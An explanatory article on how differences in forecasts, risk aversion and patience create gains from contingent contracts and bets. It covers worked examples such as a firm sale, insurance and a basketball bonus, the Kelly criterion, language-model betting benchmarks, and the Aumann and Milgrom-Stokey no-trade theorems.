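# Joint gains from differences in beliefs, risk attitudes and time preferences

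## Three differences that can be traded on

In the most familiar kind of trade, both parties gain because they want different things. Parties who want the same thing, usually money, can also both gain from a deal if they disagree about what will happen, or differ in how much uncertainty they can stand or how long they are willing to wait. Any of these differences can lead both sides to prefer a deal that depends on later events or dates over any fixed deal they could sign today.

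An entrepreneur wants to sell her fast-growing electronics-components company. She is confident about its future but the buyer is not, so they cannot agree on a price. The negotiation scholars Lax and Sebenius, who use this example in an article drawn from their 2006 book *3-D Negotiation*, propose that the buyer pay a fixed amount now and more later if the company does well.

A farmer and an insurer agree that drought strikes one year in ten. But a drought would ruin the farmer, while the insurer can spread the loss over thousands of policies, so the farmer pays a premium and the insurer takes the risk.

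Finally, two partners are dividing a project's income, part of which arrives now and part in a year. One is short of cash and the other has savings. The cash-poor partner can take most of the early money, and the patient partner can wait and receive a larger total.

### The basic terms

A *probability* here means how likely a particular person thinks an event is. Suppose the entrepreneur gives her company an 80% chance of reaching a certain sales target and the buyer gives it 30%. *Expected value* is the average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. If keeping the company is worth $10 million to her when it reaches the target and $5 million when it misses, her expected value from keeping it is 0.8 × $10 million + 0.2 × $5 million = $9 million. If we ignore risk and delay, $9 million is also her *reservation value*, the worst terms she would accept.

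The buyer could run the company somewhat better than she can, so under him it would be worth $12 million or $6 million. He puts the chance of the higher value at 30%, which gives an expected value of 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 6 = $7.8 million. He won't pay more than that, so no fixed price is acceptable to both of them.

A *contingent contract* is an agreement with payments or duties that depend on an event whose outcome is unknown when the parties sign. Here, he might pay $5.5 million now and another $5 million if the company reaches the target. She expects to receive 5.5 + 0.8 × 5 = $9.5 million, and he expects to pay 5.5 + 0.3 × 5 = $7 million. She expects to gain $0.5 million and he expects to gain $0.8 million, so the contract is an *ex ante Pareto improvement*, meaning that each party expects to benefit, judging by its own beliefs before the outcome is known. It is also a *joint gain*, an improvement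 for both over their best available fixed deal or, as here, over no deal.

Suppose the farmer's crop brings in $90,000 in a normal year and $10,000 in a drought, which has a 10% chance of happening. The expected value is $82,000. *Utility* measures how much an amount of money is worth to the person who has it, and for most people each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. If the farmer's utility is the square root of income, it is 300 in a normal year and 100 in a drought, and the average is 0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × 100 = 280. A guaranteed $78,400 also gives a utility of 280, so it is the farmer's *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount a party values exactly as much as a given gamble. It is $3,600 below the expected value because the farmer has *risk aversion*, a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average payoff. A policy that covers the whole $80,000 loss costs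 the insurer $8,000 on average, and the farmer would pay up to $11,600 for it, so a premium of $10,000 makes both better off.

A *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which a party values later payments less than earlier ones. Suppose the partners' project pays $100,000 now and $104,000 in a year, and they start from an equal split. The later $52,000 is worth $41,600 today to the cash-poor partner, whose discount rate is 25%, and $50,000 to the patient partner, whose rate is 4%. The equal split is therefore worth $91,600 to the cash-poor partner and $100,000 to the patient one. Both would prefer that the cash-poor partner take $95,000 now and nothing later, because the patient partner would then get $5,000 now and the full $104,000 in a year, which is worth $105,000 today at 4%.

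### How the idea entered negotiation theory

Howard Raiffa, a Harvard statistician and decision analyst, did much to bring this reasoning into the study of bargaining. Tsay and Bazerman (2009), in *A Decision-Making Perspective to Negotiation*, credit his 1982 book *The Art and Science of Negotiation* with turning researchers away from a game theory of "impeccably rational, supersmart people" and towards advice for negotiators facing real, fallible counterparts.

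Raiffa, in *Negotiation Analysis Supplement*, which he put online in 2003, works through a deal in which the parties differ in several ways. Mr. George has the right to drill for oil at a site, but most of his money is tied up in other ventures. Mr. Lloyd, a speculator, might share the costs. The two men have to agree on how to split each of five possible outcomes, which range from a $70,000 loss on a dry hole to a $200,000 gain. Each has his own probabilities for the outcomes and keeps them private. George gives the best outcome a 10% chance and Lloyd gives it 5%. George would like Lloyd to cover most of the loss from a dry hole, and Lloyd will want a bigger share of the good outcomes in return.

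Each man can reduce a proposed sharing plan to a certainty equivalent. In Raiffa's example, one plan is worth $5,000 to George and $13,000 to Lloyd, but other ways of dividing the same five totals could be better for both. If George insists on a plan worth at least $15,000 to him, one that both would accept may still exist, but there is little room for agreement and they may never find it.

The method also works when people disagree about amounts, because that disagreement can be restated as one about probabilities. If George thinks some outcome would bring in $30,000 and Lloyd thinks $50,000, Raiffa splits it into two outcomes, and each man gives zero probability to the one with the figure he rejects.

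Lax and Sebenius date the first systematic treatment of differences in deal design to work that Sebenius published in 1980 and 1984. They followed it with a chapter in their 1986 book *The Manager as Negotiator*. Sebenius (2017) recalls in *Howard Raiffa* that Raiffa had been his thesis adviser. The 1984 work came out of United Nations talks on the law of the sea, where governments had to settle the financial terms for mining metal-rich nodules from the deep seabed, an industry that did not yet exist. In *Negotiating the Law of the Sea*, Sebenius argued that the parties could agree because of their differences in values, expectations and attitudes toward time and risk.

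The talks are mixed evidence for the idea. The negotiators reached a sophisticated financial agreement, but financial terms don't settle who will be in charge later, and the United States, the United Kingdom, West Germany and Italy rejected the seabed regime in 1982. Bräuninger and König (2000), in *Making Rules for Governing Global Commons*, trace the rejection to the voting rules of the new seabed authority, a subject they say Sebenius's analysis of probabilities, risk aversion and time preferences left out.

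Max Bazerman and James Gillespie took the case to managers in 1999 with a *Harvard Business Review* article, "Betting on the Future: The Virtues of Contingent Contracts". Companies already tie a chief executive's pay to the share price, they observed, yet in many other negotiations people ignore contingent contracts or reject them out of hand. They listed six benefits:

- The parties can build an agreement on a difference of opinion that would otherwise block it.
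- The negotiators' biases cancel out.
- Unequal information matters less.
- Deceit comes to light.
- The parties share risk, and so reduce it.
- Each party has a reason to keep its promises.

They accepted that such contracts don't suit every situation. The list also combines several benefits that can occur separately. Sharing risk requires no disagreement, as the farmer's policy shows. Exposing deceit and motivating performance have to do with information and effort. The claim about biases is true only in a limited sense. The parties no longer have to argue about whose forecast is biased, but an overconfident seller who accepts a contingent payment is still overconfident, and will lose that payment if the target proves too high.

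In the Harvard-based Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen*, a remodeler promises to finish a room in two months and the homeowner doubts it. They could agree on a 5% bonus for finishing on time and a 5% penalty for finishing late. If the remodeler puts the chance of finishing on time at 90%, he expects to gain 4% of his fee. If the homeowner puts it at 30%, she expects to save 2%. The contract also exposes deceit, because a remodeler who had been lying about the schedule would want to avoid these terms.

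But an honest remodeler with little money in the bank might refuse too, because he can't afford the penalty. The same article cites Guhan Subramanian, a Harvard professor of law and business, who warns that a sceptical homeowner may be misinformed and end up overpaying through the bonus. The remodeler knows his crew and his other jobs, so his eagerness to bet is some evidence about the schedule. Theorists have shown that under certain assumptions this kind of inference should stop rational parties from betting at all.

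The terms a party proposes can unintentionally reveal its beliefs. *Financial risk and the burdens of contracts* describes a company that wanted an artist to put a lot of time into a set of designs and offered her a royalty. The offer suggested that the company feared poor sales and wanted to protect itself. The two sides eventually settled on an attractive fixed fee. It made sense for the company to carry the marketing risk, because it could bear the risk more easily and probably thought it was smaller than the artist did. However, the fixed fee gave her no direct reason to spend extra time on the work.

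### Trades between parties who want different goods

Most advice about creating value in negotiation concerns differences in priorities. When Egypt and Israel negotiated over the Sinai, no boundary satisfied both. Lax and Sebenius point out that Israel cared more about security and Egypt more about sovereignty, and that a demilitarized zone under the Egyptian flag gave each what it valued most. This gain did not require the two governments to differ in their forecasts, patience or tolerance for risk.

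An economist can analyze the other trades the same way by treating a dollar in a drought year and a dollar in a normal year as separate goods, and likewise a dollar today and a dollar next year. The farmer wants drought-year dollars more than the insurer does, just as Israel wanted security more than Egypt did. This works well for risk and time. It also works, formally, for the remodeler and the homeowner, since he values dollars paid only if the work finishes on time more than she does. But he values them more only because he is more confident that it will, and he could be wrong about that.

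### Why beliefs and tastes are not on the same footing

Following the economists Viktor Vanberg and James Buchanan, Bräuninger and König distinguish people's interests, meaning how they evaluate outcomes, from their theories, meaning what they predict will happen. Only theories can be true or false. Tsay and Bazerman describe a similar separation in work on bargaining. Raiffa and the behavioural researchers who followed him judged negotiators' rationality by how well they pursued their aims, and assumed nothing about what those aims were. But negotiators' beliefs can be mistaken. Tsay and Bazerman report that 68% of the MBA students in one negotiation class predicted that their results would be in the top 25%, so at least 43% of the class had to be wrong, whatever they wanted.

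Disagreement alone does not show that anyone has reasoned badly. Bell, a Harvard Business School professor writing about Raiffa, recalls that classical statisticians expected two people with the same evidence to arrive at the same probability, while Bayesians such as Raiffa allowed them to start from different prior beliefs. One outcome can't show which forecast was better, since a company with an 80% chance of reaching its target will still miss one time in five. Over many similar companies, though, forecasts of 80% and 30% can't both match how often companies reach their targets.

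If the bonus and penalty don't change how fast the remodeler works, and neither side minds the risk, then one side's expected gain equals the other's expected loss, whatever the true chance of finishing on time. Both can expect to win only because they use different probabilities. The farmer and the insurer can both benefit even if they agree on the chance of drought. At a premium of $10,000, any chance between about 9% and 12.5% leaves both better off. In the company sale, with the numbers above, both sides end up ahead whether or not the company reaches its target, because the buyer runs it better. Although the deal resembles a bet, the gain was already available, and the disagreement was an obstacle to it. Economists have proposed several competing standards for judging whether a deal like the remodeler's makes the two parties better off in any sense beyond their own expectations.

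Tastes can still be ill-considered. Tsay and Bazerman cite research finding that negotiators respond inappropriately to whether a risk is described in positive or negative terms. A farmer who buys the policy under one description but rejects it under the other, when the money and odds are the same, would probably revise that preference on reflection. The cash-poor partner may take $95,000 now in a panic and regret it. But no later event can show that the partner's discount rate was false, the way a long run of missed targets can discredit a forecast.

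In practice it can be hard to tell differences in beliefs from differences in risk attitudes. *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes* describes this problem in disputes such as lawsuits and strikes, where a risk-averse bargainer with accurate beliefs may accept the same minimum settlement as a pessimist who doesn't mind risk. Similarly, someone indifferent to risk who put the chance of drought at 14.5% would value the crop at $78,400 and pay up to $11,600 for the policy, just as the farmer would. The paper's experimenters therefore measured beliefs and risk preferences separately. They found that their average subject was both risk-averse, which lowers the minimum settlement, and optimistic, which raises it.

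### Impatience and doubt about payment

Impatience can likewise be confused with doubt about being paid. The cash-poor partner valued $52,000 in a year at $41,600 today because of a 25% discount rate. A partner who did not discount for time but thought there was a 20% chance that the money would never arrive would also value it at 0.8 × 52,000 = $41,600. Nobody could tell from the valuation alone which partner was impatient and which doubted the payment.

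They need different deals, however. A bank guarantee, or money held by a third party until the date arrives, would raise the value of the payment to the doubtful partner from $41,600 to $52,000. It would not help the impatient one, who is already sure of being paid but needs the cash sooner. The doubt is also a belief, so it can be mistaken, and the person who owes the money may know far better than the doubtful partner whether it will come. Raiffa kept this problem out of the oil example by assuming that every sharing arrangement was legally secure and that both men intended to honor it.

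## How a contingent contract uses a disagreement about the future

In the sale of the electronics company, the contingent payment kept a disagreement from blocking a deal that was good for both sides anyway. The remodeler's bonus and penalty were mainly a bet on who was right. One contract can serve both purposes, so it helps to separate the two in an example.

### Two contracts for the same firm

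A firm is waiting for a regulator to approve or reject its only product. The firm is worth $100 million to a buyer if the regulator approves the product and $20 million if not. The corresponding values to the seller are $90 million and $10 million. A sale therefore creates $10 million of value whatever the regulator decides. This is *surplus in every state*, the value a deal adds however the uncertain event turns out.

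The seller puts the chance of approval at 80%, so keeping the firm is worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74 to her. The buyer puts it at 30%, so he will pay at most 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44. No fixed price is acceptable to both, so the firm isn't sold, even though it would be worth 10 more to the buyer than to the seller with or without approval.

If the two could wait for the decision, they could agree on any price between 90 and 100 after an approval, or between 10 and 20 after a rejection. Under Contract A, they sign today and set one price from each range. The buyer pays 15 now and another 80 on approval, so the seller receives 95 for a firm worth 90 to her, or 15 for a firm worth 10. Each side gains 5 in both cases, whatever either of them believes about the regulator.

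Under contract B, the buyer pays nothing now and 110 on approval. The seller expects to receive 0.8 × 110 = 88, which is 14 more than the firm is worth to her. The buyer expects to pay 0.3 × 110 = 33 for something he values at 44, so he expects to gain 11. Their expected gains total 25, but the sale still adds only 10, and one of them will lose 10.

| | Contract A: 15 now, 80 on approval | Contract B: nothing now, 110 on approval |
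| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval: seller's gain | 5 | 20 |
| Approval: buyer's gain | 5 | −10 |
| Rejection: seller's gain | 5 | −10 |
| Rejection: buyer's gain | 5 | 20 |
| Gain the seller expects | 5 | 14 |
| Gain the buyer expects | 5 | 11 |

Contract B is contract A plus a bet of 15 at even odds. Compared with A, the seller gets 15 more if the regulator approves and 15 less if it doesn't. She expects to win 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 15 = 9 from the bet, and the buyer expects to win 0.7 × 15 − 0.3 × 15 = 6. Their combined expected gain of 15 is a *speculative gain*, which exists only because they assign different probabilities to approval. Whatever one party wins, the other loses. They could make the same bet even if the seller kept her firm, and she could sell the firm under contract A without betting.

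A sale at a fixed price can also be a bet. Suppose the forecasts were reversed, with the seller at 30% and the buyer at 80%. Keeping the firm would be worth 34 to her and owning it would be worth 84 to him, so they would easily agree on a price of, say, 59, and each would expect to gain 25. But the seller would lose 31 if the regulator approved, and the buyer would lose 39 if it didn't. Contract A would be less of a gamble here than the ordinary cash sale.

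### The odds both parties will accept

We can find the range of acceptable odds by pricing a hypothetical ticket that pays $1 if the regulator approves. Someone who puts the chance of approval at *p* and buys the ticket at price *r* expects to gain *p* − *r*, while someone who puts the chance at *q* and sells it expects to gain *r* − *q*. Both expect a gain only if *r* is above *q* and below *p*, which for the seller and buyer of the firm means between 30 and 80 cents. At 30 cents the optimist risks 3 to win 7, and at 80 cents she risks 4 to win 1.

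Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, states the same condition for two people who bet on a presidential election and have no private information. The range narrows when each has to worry about what the other might know.

The price *r* divides the total the parties expect to gain but doesn't change it, because (*p* − *r*) + (*r* − *q*) is always *p* − *q*, which here is 50 cents a ticket. The bet inside contract B has a price of 50 cents, so the optimistic seller expects to gain 30 cents a ticket and the buyer 20. At 55 cents, the midpoint of their probabilities, each would expect to gain 25.

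A middleman narrows the range. Aldous and Bruss (2023), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, describe a bookmaker who might sell tickets at 64 cents and buy them at 60. A gambler who puts the chance at 62% won't bet either way. Two people who put it at 61% and 63% could still bet with each other, but neither would bet with the bookmaker.

Aldous and Bruss call a bet at the midpoint a "gentleman's bet", because a less scrupulous person might misstate a probability to move the price. The seller could claim 40% instead of 80%, which would lower the midpoint to 35 cents. *Even Odds*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, derives a rule that removes this temptation by making the stakes depend on the reports. Each person squares their own probability of being right, subtracts the square of the probability their opponent gives them of being right, and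 puts in the difference multiplied by a fixed sum *d*. With honest reports, the seller puts in (0.8² − 0.3²)*d* = 0.55*d* and the buyer puts in (0.7² − 0.2²)*d* = 0.45*d*. Each expects to gain 0.25*d*. If the seller claims 40%, she gets better odds on a much smaller bet, and her expected gain drops to 0.09*d*.

This rule encourages people to report their beliefs honestly, but the resulting bets can be small. In the post's example, two people with $25 each, who are 99% and 67% sure of a claim, bet only $13.28 against $2.72. One commenter who tried the rule in a betting thread reported that two prominent users stopped using it because the bets were so small. Another pointed out that the bettors could make a second bet with their remaining money, and that knowing this would change what they reported for the first bet.

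### A basketball player's title bonus

In *Jessie Jumpshot*, a teaching case from a 2011 MIT OpenCourseWare course on negotiation, a star center is negotiating a one-year contract with the Boston Sharks. She needs a package worth at least $2.1 million to her, and the club will pay at most $3.0 million. A plain salary of $2.5 million would suit both, even after her agent's 5% commission, so their disagreement about the future isn't preventing a deal.

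Jessie thinks the Sharks have a 60% chance of winning the title, and the club thinks 10%. By their own estimates, each dollar of title bonus is worth 60 cents to her and costs the club 10 cents, a leverage of 6 to 1. A dollar of salary is worth 95 cents to her after commission and costs the club a dollar.

The course slides recommend "dealing off the top", which means giving Jessie as much as possible of the item with the highest leverage, then moving to the next. The case caps the bonus at $10 million. With that bonus and no salary, Jessie expects $6 million, which is $3.9 million above her minimum. The club expects to pay $1 million, which is $2 million below its maximum. The next item is the merchandising profit in a title-winning year, which Jessie estimates at $10 million and the club at $12 million. All of it is worth 0.6 × $10 million = $6 million to her, and its expected cost to the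 club is 0.1 × $12 million = $1.2 million, so the leverage is 5 to 1.

Almost all of this is speculative gain. With a salary, they could divide at most $0.9 million between them, but the bonus alone seems to produce $5.9 million. Jessie will have played the season unpaid if the Sharks don't win, and the club will owe her $10 million if they do. A bonus might also make her play harder, which would be a real benefit, but the slides' arithmetic doesn't include effort.

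*Assignment #5*, the students' instructions for the case, asks whether the Sharks should tell Jessie what they really believe. They have good reason to hesitate, because whichever side reveals its probability first also reveals the worst terms it would accept. For each $1 million of salary she gives up, Jessie would accept a bonus of just under $1.6 million, and the Sharks would offer up to $10 million.

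The agent also has reason to be unhappy, because commission is due only on salary and a deal made up of bonus and merchandising pays the agent nothing. The agent will therefore push for salary, even though it is the least efficient way to pay Jessie. According to the slides, this is why most agreements between athletes and their agents cover income "from whatever source".

### What limits the stake

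The $10 million bonus is the largest the case allows, and the parties would have gone higher if they could. Students are told to treat everyone as *risk-neutral*, caring only about expected value. A risk-neutral person who likes a bet at given odds will like it twice as much at twice the size. The seller of the firm expects to win 60 cents on every dollar she bets at even odds. If she had $200 million, she would bet all of it and expect to win $120 million, even though she thinks she has a one-in-five chance of losing everything. The buyer expects to win 40 cents on the dollar, so both would keep raising the bet until they reached a cap or one of them ran out of money.

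Risk aversion limits the stake because, as the stake rises, each extra dollar lost hurts more and each extra dollar won matters less. A common model gives each person a *risk tolerance* T, the dollar amount at which they are roughly indifferent to an even chance of winning T or losing half of T. *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (2017) derives the best wager at even odds, which is T/2 multiplied by the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the bettor's estimated probability of winning. With a tolerance of $30 million, someone who is 80% sure should bet about $21 million, and someone who is 99% sure about $69 million. The paper also covers people who underweight high probabilities. They bet less than their beliefs justify, so a small stake doesn't always mean a weak belief.

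When both parties are risk-averse, the bet has to suit them both. Spier and Prescott (2019), in *Contracting on Litigation*, work out the best contract between two people who disagree about a trial. Applied to a yes-or-no event, their result sets the difference between what one party pays the other in the two outcomes:

[ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))] ÷ (1/T₁ + 1/T₂)

The top line measures the disagreement, and the bottom line measures the parties' combined aversion to risk. If Jessie had a risk tolerance of $1 million and the club were risk-neutral, the best bonus would be about $2.6 million instead of $10 million.

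The calculation for the firm needs one more term, because the firm's value differs by $80 million depending on the regulator's decision. If the seller and buyer had equal risk tolerance and agreed on the chance of approval, they would share that difference equally, with $40 million of the price depending on approval. Their disagreement adds about 1.12T, where T is each side's risk tolerance. If T is $20 million, the best payment on approval is about $62 million. It rises to $80 million, as in contract A, if T is $36 million, and to $110 million, as in contract B, if T is $63 million. Judging by their own beliefs, the seller and buyer should therefore prefer contract B only if they can comfortably bear its losses.

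Litigants sign contracts like these. Spier and Prescott mention a malpractice case in which a "high-low" agreement, which sets a floor and a ceiling on what the defendant pays, cut a $30 million jury award to $5.3 million. Their model also covers contracts that raise the stakes. In one of their examples, the plaintiff expects an average award of $90,000 and the defendant expects $50,000. At one level of risk aversion, the best contract has the defendant pay 50 cents for each dollar the court awards, plus or minus a fixed sum. If the litigants are half as risk-averse, the defendant pays the full dollar. If they are a quarter as risk-averse, the defendant pays two dollars for each dollar awarded, so both sides take on more risk than they would without a contract.

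A contingent contract has the opposite effect on settlement from the one it had on the sale of the firm. Settling out of court saves both sides the cost of a trial, so settlement offers a surplus in every state. With the original numbers and no contingent contract, Spier and Prescott's formulas imply that the two sides would settle however cheap the trial was. If they can sign a contingent contract, they will go to trial whenever their combined trial costs are below $10,000, giving up a certain saving for the chance to bet.

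### Repeated bets and mistaken probabilities

Someone who bets many times needs to keep enough money to continue. If the seller staked everything on each of ten even-odds bets, with an 80% chance of winning each, she would have only an 11% chance of ending with any money. The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956, gives the fraction of wealth to stake on each bet for the fastest long-run growth. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) states the formula as (*bp* − (1 − *p*))/*b*, where *p* is the probability of winning and *b* is the profit on each dollar staked if the bet wins. At even odds *b* is 1, so with an 80% chance of winning, the seller should stake 60% of her money each time.

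That advice depends on her 80% estimate being accurate. If the true chance is 65%, every bet is still in her favour, but staking 60% of her money each time will lose her about 1.5% per bet in the long run. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) explains that the Kelly rule treats a forecaster's disagreement with the market as a true advantage, so an error in the forecast can make the stake much too large. The usual remedy is to bet less. The trading agent in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount because its probabilities are only estimates. If the seller did the same, her money would grow by about 3.5% per bet at the true chance of 65%.

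Grady and colleagues tested how well language models handle this problem by having them bet through a simulated season of English football at real bookmakers' odds. Every model lost money on average, and several went broke in some runs. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%. The bookmakers' margin of about 5% made it hard to profit, but the researchers also found the models were poor at allowing for errors in their own estimates.

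Bettors with almost the same beliefs can still choose very different stakes. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) let four AI models bet up to $100 of virtual money on each of the tournament's 104 matches. All four agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches. Gemini 3.1 Pro staked $84 on average, close to what a risk-neutral bettor would stake under that limit. Grok staked more as its confidence rose. Claude Opus 4.8 tended to stake more when it was less confident, because it was backing outcomes it thought the market had underpriced. Claude mentioned the betting market in every forecast, bet against the market's favourite 58% of the time, and was the only one of the four to lose money. Favourites did unusually well in this tournament, which hurt anyone who bet against them.

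## When willingness to bet should change your mind

In the last section, the seller of the firm put the chance of approval at 80% and the buyer put it at 30%, and negotiating changed neither estimate. Real negotiators might wonder why the other side is so keen to bet. A buyer who will bet $15 million at even odds that the application will be rejected may have heard something about it that the seller hasn't. Between 1976 and 1982, economists worked out when this suspicion should stop people from betting.

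### A bet that falls apart

Someone rolls a four-sided die out of sight. Ana learns whether the roll is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Ben learns only whether it is a 4. Each knows what sort of information the other gets. A ticket pays $1 if the roll is 1 or 4.

The roll is a 1. Ana knows it is 1 or 2, so she gives the ticket a 1/2 chance of paying. Ben knows it is 1, 2 or 3, so he gives it 1/3. Ana offers to buy the ticket from Ben for 40 cents. She expects to gain 10 cents and he expects to gain about 7, so he says yes.

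Ben's yes rules out a 4, because on a 4 he would have known that the ticket was going to pay and refused to sell. Ana already knew that the roll wasn't a 4, and she confirms that she still wants to buy. If she had seen a high roll, she would have concluded from Ben's yes that it was a 3 and the ticket was worthless, and she would have backed out. Since she doesn't, Ben can rule out a 3 as well. He now knows that the roll is 1 or 2, so he also puts the ticket's chance of paying at 1/2, and he won't take 40 cents for a ticket worth 50 on average.

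Ben could have reached the same conclusion without a second round by asking when the sale would go through. He would sell on a 1, 2 or 3. On a high roll, Ana would realize from Ben's willingness to sell that it was a 3, so she would buy only on a low roll. A sale could therefore happen only on a 1 or a 2, when 40 cents is too little.

### What the theorems require

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) uses the same four states to show that two people can know each other's probabilities without those probabilities being *common knowledge*. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Before they discuss the ticket, Ana knows that Ben's probability is 1/3, and Ben knows that Ana's is 1/2. But Ben thinks the roll could be a 3, in which case Ana wouldn't know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1, so he can't be sure that she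 knows it. Aumann proved that two people who start with the same probabilities can't have common knowledge that they now disagree.

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information trade and common knowledge*, extended the reasoning from opinions to trades. James Sebenius had argued that differing expectations helped governments agree on the law of the sea. In *Don't Bet on It* (1982), he and Geanakoplos showed that when two people discuss a bet, the discussion can reveal enough private information to make the bet unacceptable, as it did for Ana and Ben.

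A *prior* is the set of probabilities a person holds before receiving private information. The three results need different premises:

| | Premises | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aumann | Two people have the same prior and update it correctly. Their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge. | Those probabilities are equal. |
| Milgrom and Stokey | Nobody likes risk for its own sake. Earlier trading has used up every mutual gain. Traders agree on how to interpret new information. It is common knowledge that the proposed trade is possible and acceptable to everyone. | Nobody expects to gain from the trade. If all are risk-averse, they don't trade. |
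| Geanakoplos and Sebenius | Two people have the same prior. It is common knowledge what each of them is able to observe. | Talking over a proposed bet makes it unacceptable. |

Aumann's proof starts with the smallest set of possibilities that both people commonly know to contain the truth. If Ana would give the event the same probability whatever she had seen within that set, then the event must have that probability over the set as a whole. The same goes for Ben. Both probabilities are for the same event over the same set and come from the same prior, so they are equal. In the die example, the set at first contains all four rolls, and Ben's probability is 1/3 on three of them and 1 on the other. After the two rounds of offers, the set contains only 1 and 2, and both people give the event a probability of 1/2.

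People can agree on a probability without having pooled what they know. If Ana sees one of two tossed coins and Ben sees the other, each will put the chance that the coins match at 1/2, whether they see heads or tails. Together they know whether the coins match, but neither learns anything from hearing the other's probability.

Milgrom and Stokey describe a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the season and wonders whether to speculate on it. If earlier trading has already given everyone the insurance they want, another trader will take the opposite side only in the hope of winning, so that trader's acceptance is bad news. The economist Milton Harris called the result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's joke that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

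The traders don't need the same prior for this. They can disagree about how likely a drought is, provided they agree on how likely a given crop report would be if a drought were coming. They will have placed any bets that their disagreement made attractive before the report comes out. Under these conditions, the firm's seller and buyer might bet once on approval, but they would have no reason to bet again when private news arrived. According to *Preferences, common knowledge and speculative trade*, traders don't even need to be risk-averse or agree on how to interpret the news if they could write contracts on every contingency beforehand. Traders who would interpret a crop report differently could then have bet in advance on what it would contain.

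If nobody trades on private information, it is hard to see how the information gets into prices. Milgrom and Stokey left this question to models of how prices form. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that their premises remove the need for such a model, because they assume that every trader can calculate the new equilibrium price. Their theorem is therefore better evidence about which trades careful people should refuse than about how a market reaches its price.

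### Relaxing the assumptions

Suppose Ben thinks the die is loaded, with a 10% chance of a 1, 40% of a 2 and 25% each of a 3 and a 4. After ruling out a 3 and a 4, he gives the ticket a 20% chance of paying and is still glad to sell it for 40 cents. Ana thinks the die is fair and is still glad to buy it. They make the bet even though both know that they now have the same information.

The bet can also survive if both people are rational but one doubts that the other is. If Ben thinks Ana isn't paying attention and will repeat her offer whatever he answers, he learns nothing when she repeats it, so he stays at 1/3 and sells.

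Briefly considering the other side's position may not be enough. In an example from Milgrom and Stokey, two people consider an even bet of $1, and each has partial information about which of five signals has occurred. When signal 3 occurs, the first person knows that it is 3 or 4, the second knows that it is 2 or 3, and each sees a two-thirds chance of winning. The first person works out that the second would accept on either a 3 or a 4, and concludes that the second's acceptance gives no information about which signal occurred. The second person reasons the same way, and they bet. To see the problem, they would have to start from signals 1 and 5, where one of them would certainly refuse, and work inwards. They could then rule out 2 and 4 as well, leaving only signal 3, where the true odds are even.

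People also make mistakes in interpreting their own information. Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, asks how serious these mistakes must be before betting becomes possible. In one example, three states have probabilities of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, and a bet wins $1 in the middle state and loses $1 in the other two. The bettor recognizes the middle state when it occurs. In either of the other states, the bettor still thinks the middle one is possible, not realizing that they would have recognized it. The bet therefore always looks favourable, but it loses 14 cents on average.

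Some errors are relatively harmless. Someone who notices when their horse is winning but ignores signs that it is losing isn't necessarily an easy target, because without good news they still think both outcomes are possible. Geanakoplos shows that betting in equilibrium remains impossible if people never rule out the truth, always recognize a circumstance when it occurs if they are able to recognize it at all, and remember facts in a fixed order. More serious errors allow people to bet even when it is common knowledge that they are betting, but only still worse errors allow them to agree to disagree.

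The premise about who knows what is less demanding than it looks. Aumann imagines two people who privately toss the same coin. They don't know its bias and start out thinking every bias is equally likely. One gets three heads in four tosses and puts the chance of heads next time at 2/3. The other gets one head in four and puts it at 1/3. A single toss that came up heads would also justify 2/3, so if neither knows how often the other tossed, neither can tell how much weight the other's number deserves. But if they also share a prior about the number of tosses, and keep exchanging revised probabilities, they will end up with the same probability. The common prior then has to cover everything each might know about the other's sources.

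### Can rational people start from different priors?

Most intellectuals think it is rational to disagree and are surprised to learn how often theory implies otherwise, according to *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Whether disagreement is rational depends heavily on the *common prior*, the assumption that people's probabilities differ only because they have seen different information. In models with finitely many states, a common prior exists exactly when there is no bet that everyone would expect to win in every state, so assuming a common prior is close to assuming that people won't bet.

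The game theorist John Harsanyi defended the assumption in the 1960s, arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann, whose theorem relies on it, acknowledged that people who respect each other's opinions do disagree strongly. This might count against Harsanyi, but Aumann didn't think it was conclusive, because people can respect each other's judgment and still suspect each other of systematic bias.

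Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists who let each person have their own tastes won't let them have their own probabilities. Leonard Savage's standard theory of choice under uncertainty derives both separately for each person. *Bargaining Over Bets* (2008) gives a different reason to allow separate priors, which is that some disagreements might persist even if people shared all their information, perhaps because of ingrained biases. That is a good reason to include different priors when describing how people behave, but it doesn't make the differences rational.

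Different priors can explain behaviour that a common prior would rule out. *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations* (Harrison and Kreps, 1978) describes a share that pays either $1 or nothing each period. Two groups of investors see the same history but interpret it differently. After a dividend, the first group puts the chance of another next period at 1/3 and the second puts it at 3/4. After a period without a dividend, the first group puts the chance of one next period at 1/2 and the second puts it at 1/3. Both groups value a dollar next period at 75 cents today.

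Investors who had to keep the share forever would pay at most $1.45 after a period without a dividend and $1.91 after a dividend. But the first group can buy when there has been no dividend, wait for one, and sell to the second group, who will take the dividend as a sign of more to come. The second group can plan to sell back when the dividends stop. Once both groups allow for these resales, the lowest equilibrium prices are about $1.85 and $2.08, more than anyone thinks the dividends are worth.

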